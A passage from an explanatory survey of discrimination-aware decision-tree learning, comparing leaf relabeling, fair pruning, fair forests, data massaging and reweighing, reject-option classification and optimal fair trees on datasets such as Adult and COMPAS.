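Zahid and colleagues tested FairUDT with logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on three datasets. One of these, COMPAS, contains US criminal records and has race as its sensitive attribute.

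| Dataset | Gap between groups, before | Gap, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18 points | 7 points | 86% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 17 points | 0 points | 67% | 65% |
| German Credit | 10 points | 3 points | 76% | 76% |

These accuracies use the original test labels. The paper also reports higher accuracies on test labels that FairUDT had altered, but these partly measure agreement with those changes. The researchers used the threshold that worked best for each dataset, which probably inflates the results.

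In a direct comparison on the Adult data, FairUDT and the 2010 method with the sum and relabeling had similar results. The 2010 method left a gap of 8 points with an accuracy of 82%, and FairUDT left a gap of 9 points with an accuracy of 83%. FairUDT did better on a measure that compares the two groups' rates of correct and mistaken positive predictions, where its average difference was 1 point, compared with 4 for the 2010 method. FairUDT's main advantage is probably that it changes fewer people's labels. But because it picks those people at random within a leaf, two women with the same record can end up with different labels.

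### Pruning the tree instead

Bagriacik and Otero object that relabeling leaves a large tree as large as before, and so just as hard to understand. They build fairness into pruning instead. Their starting point is the pruning step of C4.5, which works upward from the bottom of a finished tree and replaces a group of splits with a single leaf or branch if this lowers the estimated error rate. They tested three other conditions for making the replacement:

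- Fair-Only requires a lower discrimination score.
- FairXError requires a lower product of discrimination score and error rate.
- Fair&Error requires both to be lower.

A threshold can demand that the discrimination score, or the product in FairXError, fall by at least 50% or 80%.

On the Adult data with sex as the sensitive attribute, ordinary pruning produced a tree with 58 nodes, a discrimination score of 17.7% and an accuracy of 85.7%. Fair-Only with the 80% threshold produced a tree with 5 nodes, a discrimination score of 2.9% and an accuracy of 80.3%. Across 19 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, this version had the best average rank on discrimination, 3.84 compared with 4.21 for relabeling. Its average rank on accuracy was also slightly better than relabeling's, at 4.58 compared with 4.79.

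These differences are small, and the relabeling program started from a different kind of tree. Relabeling had a clearly higher AUC, measured here between people with the labels + and −. On the Adult data, relabeling reached 0.80, while Fair-Only reached 0.58, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Some of the pruned trees had shrunk to a single node, which treats everyone equally only because it gives everyone the same prediction.

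### Forests and business processes

Abebe, Lucchese and Orlando (2022), in *EiFFFeL*, extended relabeling to random forests. The simple addition of leaf contributions no longer works there, because a flip in one tree changes the forest's prediction only for people on whom the trees are closely divided. The program therefore recalculates the forest's score after every step. It picks the most discriminatory tree and either flips all the leaves in it that would help, or only the one with the best ratio. It stops when the score reaches the target or the loss of accuracy reaches a limit. (The printed pseudocode has a sign the wrong way round and would pick the leaves that make discrimination worse, but the text makes the intention clear.)

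On the Adult data, an ordinary forest had an accuracy of 85% and a score of 20%. With a target score of 1%, flipping one leaf at a time lowered the score to 0 and the accuracy to 81%. When the researchers capped the loss of accuracy at one percentage point, the score still fell to 8%. On COMPAS, flipping one leaf at a time lowered the score from 30% to 4% and the accuracy from 69% to 64%. Flipping whole trees reached the 1% target but cut the accuracy to 44%, so flipping single leaves is worth the extra effort.

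Abebe and colleagues also grew forests with the sum criterion before relabeling leaves. This helped in one setting on COMPAS but usually made the results worse, and they advise against it. They think ordinary splitting produces more varied trees for relabeling to work on. Their results are evidence, at least for forests, against combining the sum criterion with relabeling, as Kamiran and colleagues had settled on doing for single trees.

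Qafari and van der Aalst applied relabeling to process mining, which analyzes an organization's event logs to find out, for example, why some cases take too long. A decision tree may attribute the delays to the busiest employees, which is unfair to them and gives managers no new information. Treating "handled by a busy employee" as the sensitive attribute steers the tree toward other causes. In a log of building permit applications, to which the researchers had added an artificial bias, relabeling with a target of 5% reduced the discrimination score from 26% to 5% and the accuracy from 84% to 79%.

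They also let users restrict the flips to one direction, since flipping a leaf from "on time" to "delayed" would add delays that never happened. This restriction can make the target unreachable. Flips in the permitted direction can also produce false labels. In one tree, the program relabeled a leaf of nine cases as on time, although all nine had been late. The lost accuracy is a real loss here because a delay in an event log is a fact, unlike a bank's recorded labels, some of which the bank may suspect are wrong.

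## What the experiments showed, and how the method compares with cleaning the data

In the abstract of their 2010 technical report, Kamiran and colleagues claim that their trees discriminate less than the models of earlier methods, "with only little loss in accuracy". Several of those methods were the group's own ways of cleaning the training data. Kamiran and Calders introduced massaging in 2009, and they and Pechenizkiy added reweighing that December. A sampling-based variant followed in 2010. Kamiran and Calders brought the cleaning methods together in their 2012 journal article.

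### Massaging, reweighing and sampling

Massaging changes some women's labels from − to + and the same number of men's labels from + to −, so the total number of + labels stays the same. Removing the whole gap takes

(discrimination score) × (number of men) × (number of women) / (number of people)

swaps. For the bank's ten clients this is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1, so one woman and one man are enough. For the whole Adult census file it would be about 2,100 women and as many men, or 8.6% of all labels.

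To choose the people, the program trains an ordinary classifier, called a ranker, to estimate each person's probability of being +. It then picks the women labeled − with the highest probabilities and the men labeled + with the lowest. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, explain why borderline people are the most likely to be harmed or helped by bias. If a biased decision maker adds a few points to men's scores and takes a few from women's, the decision changes only for people near the threshold.

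In the 2013 chapter, Kamiran and colleagues rank the bank's clients with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the attributes as independent within each class. The table shows the probabilities and what three cleaning methods do with each row:

| Row | Sex | Recorded label | Probability of + | Label after massaging | Weight in reweighing | Copies after preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
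| 1 | m | + | 0.99 | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | m | + | 0.90 | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | m | + | 0.92 | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | m | + | 0.76 | **−** | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | m | − | 0.44 | − | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | f | − | 0.09 | − | 0.67 | 1 |
| 7 | f | − | 0.66 | **+** | 0.67 | 0 |
| 8 | f | + | 0.66 | + | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | f | − | 0.02 | − | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | f | + | 0.92 | + | 1.5 | 1 |

Massaging swaps the labels of the woman in row 7 and the man in row 4. Three men and three women now have the label +, so the discrimination score of the data falls from 40% to 0. All the natives are now labeled + and all the non-natives are labeled −, so a tree trained on the massaged rows splits on ethnicity and stops. It makes the same predictions as the three-leaf tree after relabeling, with a discrimination score of 0 and an accuracy of 80% on the original labels.

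Reweighing leaves the labels alone and makes some people count for more than others in training. Each person's weight is

(share of people expected in their combination of sex and label) / (share observed),

where the expected share assumes that sex and label are independent. Half the clients are women and 60% of all clients are +, so 30% should be women with the label +. Only 20% are, which gives these women a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. The other weights are 0.67 for women with −, 0.75 for men with + and 2 for the man with −. (The chapter's introduction mentions higher weights for unsuccessful women, but its formula gives them lower ones.) With these weights, 60% of each sex is +, and the score of the data is again 0.

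This time the tree doesn't change. With ordinary information gain calculated using the weights, the tree still splits on ethnicity first and then separates the non-native with a university degree, so it keeps its three leaves and its score of 20%. In the weighted data, it gives + to 60% of the men and 73% of the women, so it appears to favor women. But the bank's real customers aren't weighted, and among them the tree still favors men.

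For learning programs that cannot use weights, sampling builds a new dataset by copying some people and leaving others out. The bank needs three men and three women with +, and two of each with −. Uniform sampling picks the people to copy or leave out at random within each combination of sex and label. Preferential sampling uses the ranker to pick borderline cases first, so it drops rows 4 and 7 and doubles rows 5 and 8. In the new dataset, ethnicity again separates the labels perfectly, and the tree is the same as after massaging.

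Massaging and preferential sampling, which single out borderline people, therefore fix the bank's tree, but reweighing, which treats everyone with the same sex and label alike, does not. Ten rows are weak evidence, but Kamiran and Calders found something similar on real data, where the same two methods were especially good at lowering discrimination with minimal loss of accuracy.

In the example, massaging removes the gap between the sexes but widens the one between ethnic groups. The share of records labeled + rises from 83% to 100% for natives and falls from 25% to 0% for non-natives. Relabeling the three-leaf tree has the same effect because it leads to the same predictions. The 2013 chapter warns of this side effect in general terms, with age as its example.

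### Results on the Adult census data

The chapter's main experiment uses the Adult dataset, which covers 32,650 men and 16,192 women and has a discrimination score of 19.45% in its recorded labels. An ordinary decision tree that did not use sex for its predictions was 86.01% accurate and had a discrimination score of 16.65%.

Changing only the splitting rule did not reduce discrimination significantly. Kamiran and colleagues call this a "surprising failure" and ask for more research into its causes. The weaknesses of judging splits one at a time by entropy are a plausible explanation, but the chapter includes no test of any explanation. According to Zhang and Ntoutsi, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy had already acknowledged in the 2010 tree paper that the new splitting rules need relabeling to make a significant difference.

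Cleaning the data worked much better. Ordinary trees trained on preprocessed data reached a discrimination score of 3.32% with an accuracy of 84.44%. Preprocessing lowered discrimination by 13.3 points and accuracy by 1.6 points.

This loss of accuracy is smaller than the theoretical trade-off might suggest. With the proportions of men and women in Adult, Kamiran and Calders's formula gives a minimum loss of 5.9 points for a classifier that starts by reproducing every recorded label. A real tree already misclassifies 14% of people. Changing an uncertain prediction therefore has a good chance of correcting an error, which offsets part of the loss.

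High accuracy is easy to reach on this dataset because only about 24% of the people earn more than $50,000. A program that predicts a low income for everyone is right 76% of the time and has a discrimination score of 0. The ordinary tree is 10 points more accurate than that, and the tree trained on cleaned data loses about a sixth of this improvement.

Relabeling brought the discrimination score down to 0, compared with 3.32%, which supports the claim of lower discrimination than earlier methods. It is harder to judge whether the loss of accuracy was also "little", because the chapter describes the accuracy as "reasonably high" and shows it only on a graph whose scale starts at 80%. For the sum criterion with relabeling, Zahid and colleagues report a gap of 8 points at 82% accuracy, which is worse in both discrimination and accuracy than the chapter's result for cleaned data. The two experiments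 are not directly comparable, but the method's advantage over preprocessing is clearly not certain.

Most of the benefit comes from a correction made after the tree is finished, and the same correction works on a tree grown in the ordinary way. This suggests almost the opposite of the abstract's claim that the method pushes the requirement "deeply into a decision tree learner".

### Cleaning the data or relabeling the tree

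The main advantage of cleaning the data is that any learning program can use the result, which matters because trees are not the best classifiers for every dataset. A bank that already uses logistic regression can keep it and change only the training data. Relabeling works on the leaves of a tree, so any other kind of model would need its own correction.

The main disadvantage of cleaning the data is that it offers no guarantee, as the reweighed bank data show. It also cannot remove discrimination that the learning program adds. In one of Zhang and Ntoutsi's experiments, an ordinary tree trained on the Adult data had a discrimination score of 22.59%, compared with 19.45% in the records. Relabeling changes the predictions directly, whatever the source of their bias, and can continue until the score on a validation set reaches the target.

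Massaging and reweighing, unlike relabeling, keep the proportion of + labels fixed, at least in the training data. For a bank with a limited number of loans, this is a good reason to clean the data first. But someone who uses massaging to protect several attributes separately has to clean the data and train again for each one. Kamiran and colleagues found in 2018 that the computing time for massaging therefore grew in proportion to the number of attributes.

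A bank could combine the two methods by training a tree on cleaned data and then relabeling leaves if the score is still too high. With the reweighed bank data, flipping the leaf for non-natives with a degree would lower the score enough. On a larger dataset, a tree that starts with a score near 3% should need fewer flips than one that starts near 17%, and so lose less accuracy to relabeling.

The choice of cleaning method also depends on whether the data will be used only for training. The chapter discusses a method by Luong and colleagues (2011), which looks for women who were treated differently from similar men and changes labels until the records are consistent. Kamiran and colleagues think the resulting dataset is probably more desirable legally, because it contains fewer unexplained inconsistencies. Massaging changes only as many labels as needed to close the overall gap, which suits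 classifier training better but leaves many individual cases of unequal treatment in the records.

### Later comparisons

Zhang and Ntoutsi tested the 2010 splitting rule without relabeling. They added it to a Hoeffding tree, which learns from a stream of records and makes each split once there are enough records to choose it confidently. They used the tree to predict each new person's label before training it on the true one.

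On the Adult data, the ordinary Hoeffding tree had a discrimination score of 22.59%. With the 2010 rule the score was 22.61%, and the two trees looked much alike. Zhang and Ntoutsi's own rule, fair information gain, lowered the score to 16.29% and the accuracy from 83.91% to 81.83%. On a larger census file, with 299,285 people, it lowered the score from 6.84% to 3.20% and the accuracy from 95.06% to 94.28%. (The paper prints the relative loss of accuracy as 8.20%, but its own figures give 0.82%.)

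This independently confirms that the 2010 splitting rule does little on its own. It does not test the complete method, because Zhang and Ntoutsi left out the relabeling, which is hard to apply when the leaves keep changing. Their improvement on Adult is also modest, since their score of 16.29% is about what the 2013 chapter reports for an ordinary tree trained on the full dataset at once.

The complete method did better in a test by Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Discrimination-Aware Association Rule Mining for Unbiased Data Analytics*. They compared it, using the sum criterion and relabeling, with a classifier of their own called DAAR, which learns a list of if-then rules and lets the matching rules vote. They used three datasets, each with equal numbers of the two labels:

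- 4,920 Australian traffic incidents, with the identity of the incident manager as the sensitive attribute
- 600 German loan applicants, with a combination of sex and marital status
- 1,200 people from US census data, with race

The 2010 method had the lowest discrimination score on all three datasets, with DAAR second, but it was less accurate than DAAR each time. On the traffic data, the difference in accuracy was small and not statistically significant. On the German data, it was highly significant, and the 2010 method was the least accurate of four methods, whose accuracies ranged from 60% to 68%. Guessing would give 50%. The 2010 method was also less accurate on the German data than DAAR models with similar discrimination scores, so a looser discrimination target would not have eliminated the difference.

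DAAR scores higher because it removes only rules that mention the sensitive attribute, such as "female and renting, so a bad risk", and only if the rule's outcome is much more common for one sex than for the other. It treats all other rules as free of discrimination, so it does nothing about proxies, which were the reason for developing the 2010 method. It also keeps the sensitive attribute as an input, so some of its remaining rules may use a person's sex directly.

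Kamiran later moved away from changing the tree. The method in the 2018 paper leaves the classifier unchanged and changes only uncertain predictions. If the classifier's probability for the predicted label is at or below a chosen limit, a woman gets + and a man gets −. With a limit of 0.77 and the bank's naive Bayes probabilities, this rule gives + to rows 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 10, the same six people who have the label + after massaging.

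Kamiran and colleagues compared this approach with a pool of earlier methods, including the 2010 tree. The table gives the highest accuracy that each side achieved with a discrimination score of 5%:

| Dataset | Score in the data | Earlier methods | 2018 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.45% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| Dutch census of 2001 | 29.85% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| Communities and Crime | 43.14% | 67% | 77% |

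The difference is negligible on Adult and large on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities with race as the sensitive attribute. Because the figures pool the earlier methods, they are only an upper limit on what the 2010 tree achieved. The newer approach also has an advantage that may be illegal to use. The 2010 method uses sex only in training, but the newer one requires each person's sex when it makes a decision, and it can give two people with otherwise identical records different answers because one is a woman.

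In another experiment, Kamiran and colleagues trained on the Dutch census of 1971, which had a discrimination score of 58.66%, and tested on the census of 2001, which had a score less than half as large. In this test, widening the range of predictions that the program changes raised accuracy until the discrimination score had fallen to about 20%. All the accuracy losses reported in this section come from tests on labels about as biased as the training data, so they may overstate the real loss.

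### What optimal trees add, and what they cost

Instead of growing a tree one split at a time and correcting it afterwards, Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, choose all the splits and predictions together. They look for the tree of a given depth that minimizes

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (discrimination),

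where λ sets the weight of fairness. They write this as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns record which attribute each split uses, which leaf each person reaches and what each leaf predicts. A general-purpose solver then searches for the best combination. It can ignore large numbers of trees without trying them, by proving that none of them could beat the best tree found so far.

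If the discrimination score is the penalty, the three-leaf bank tree has an objective value of 0.1 + 0.2λ, and the tree that splits only on ethnicity has a value of 0.2. The program selects the tree with the lower value, which is the ethnicity tree when λ is above 0.5. Relabeling gives the same predictions here, so the exact method has no advantage on the bank's table. It can help in larger problems, where the fairest accurate tree may need splits that the ordinary program would not choose.

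Aghaei and colleagues tested their approach on Taiwanese credit card data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and on Adult and COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute. They compared it with the sum criterion, with and without relabeling. On average, their trees had less discrimination and higher accuracy than those from the competing methods. Among the trees with the least discrimination, however, theirs were only slightly more accurate than those from the 2010 method.

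The comparison also favors the newer approach in how it measures discrimination. Aghaei and colleagues measured whether people with similar records but a different gender or race get the same prediction. Their program minimizes this kind of discrimination directly, while the 2010 method reduces the difference between the groups' overall rates. A relabeled tree can equalize those rates and still treat similar people differently.

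The computing times were very different:

| Dataset | Aghaei and colleagues | Sum criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 18,421 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Adult | 15,945 seconds | 23 seconds |
| COMPAS | 18,162 seconds | 5 seconds |

The exact method took between about 280 and 3,800 times as long, although each training sample had at most 5,000 people. Two of the three average times exceed the researchers' limit of five hours (18,000 seconds), so the solver must usually have stopped before proving that its tree was optimal. The trees may therefore not be the best possible. Aghaei and colleagues argue that a nearly optimal tree typically appears early in the search, and that a few hours of training matter little for a model that makes each prediction in milliseconds. That argument is reasonable for a bank that trains one model a year, but less so for someone who wants to compare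 many depths and values of λ.

Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Decision Trees*, reduced the time by several orders of magnitude with dynamic programming. If only accuracy matters, a program can find the best subtree for each branch separately. A fairness limit prevents this, because a subtree that favors men may be acceptable if another favors women by as much. Their program therefore keeps several candidates for each branch and calculates the range of discrimination that the complete tree could still have. It discards a candidate if no complete tree containing it could meet the limit, or if another candidate is sure to do at least as well.

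Exact optimization can also replace the greedy step used to correct a finished tree. Bagriacik and Otero's FADE method uses a mixed-integer program to edit an existing tree so that the difference between the groups' positive rates is within a set limit, while keeping the tree as close as possible to the original. This suits an organization that already relies on a tree and wants to keep most of it.
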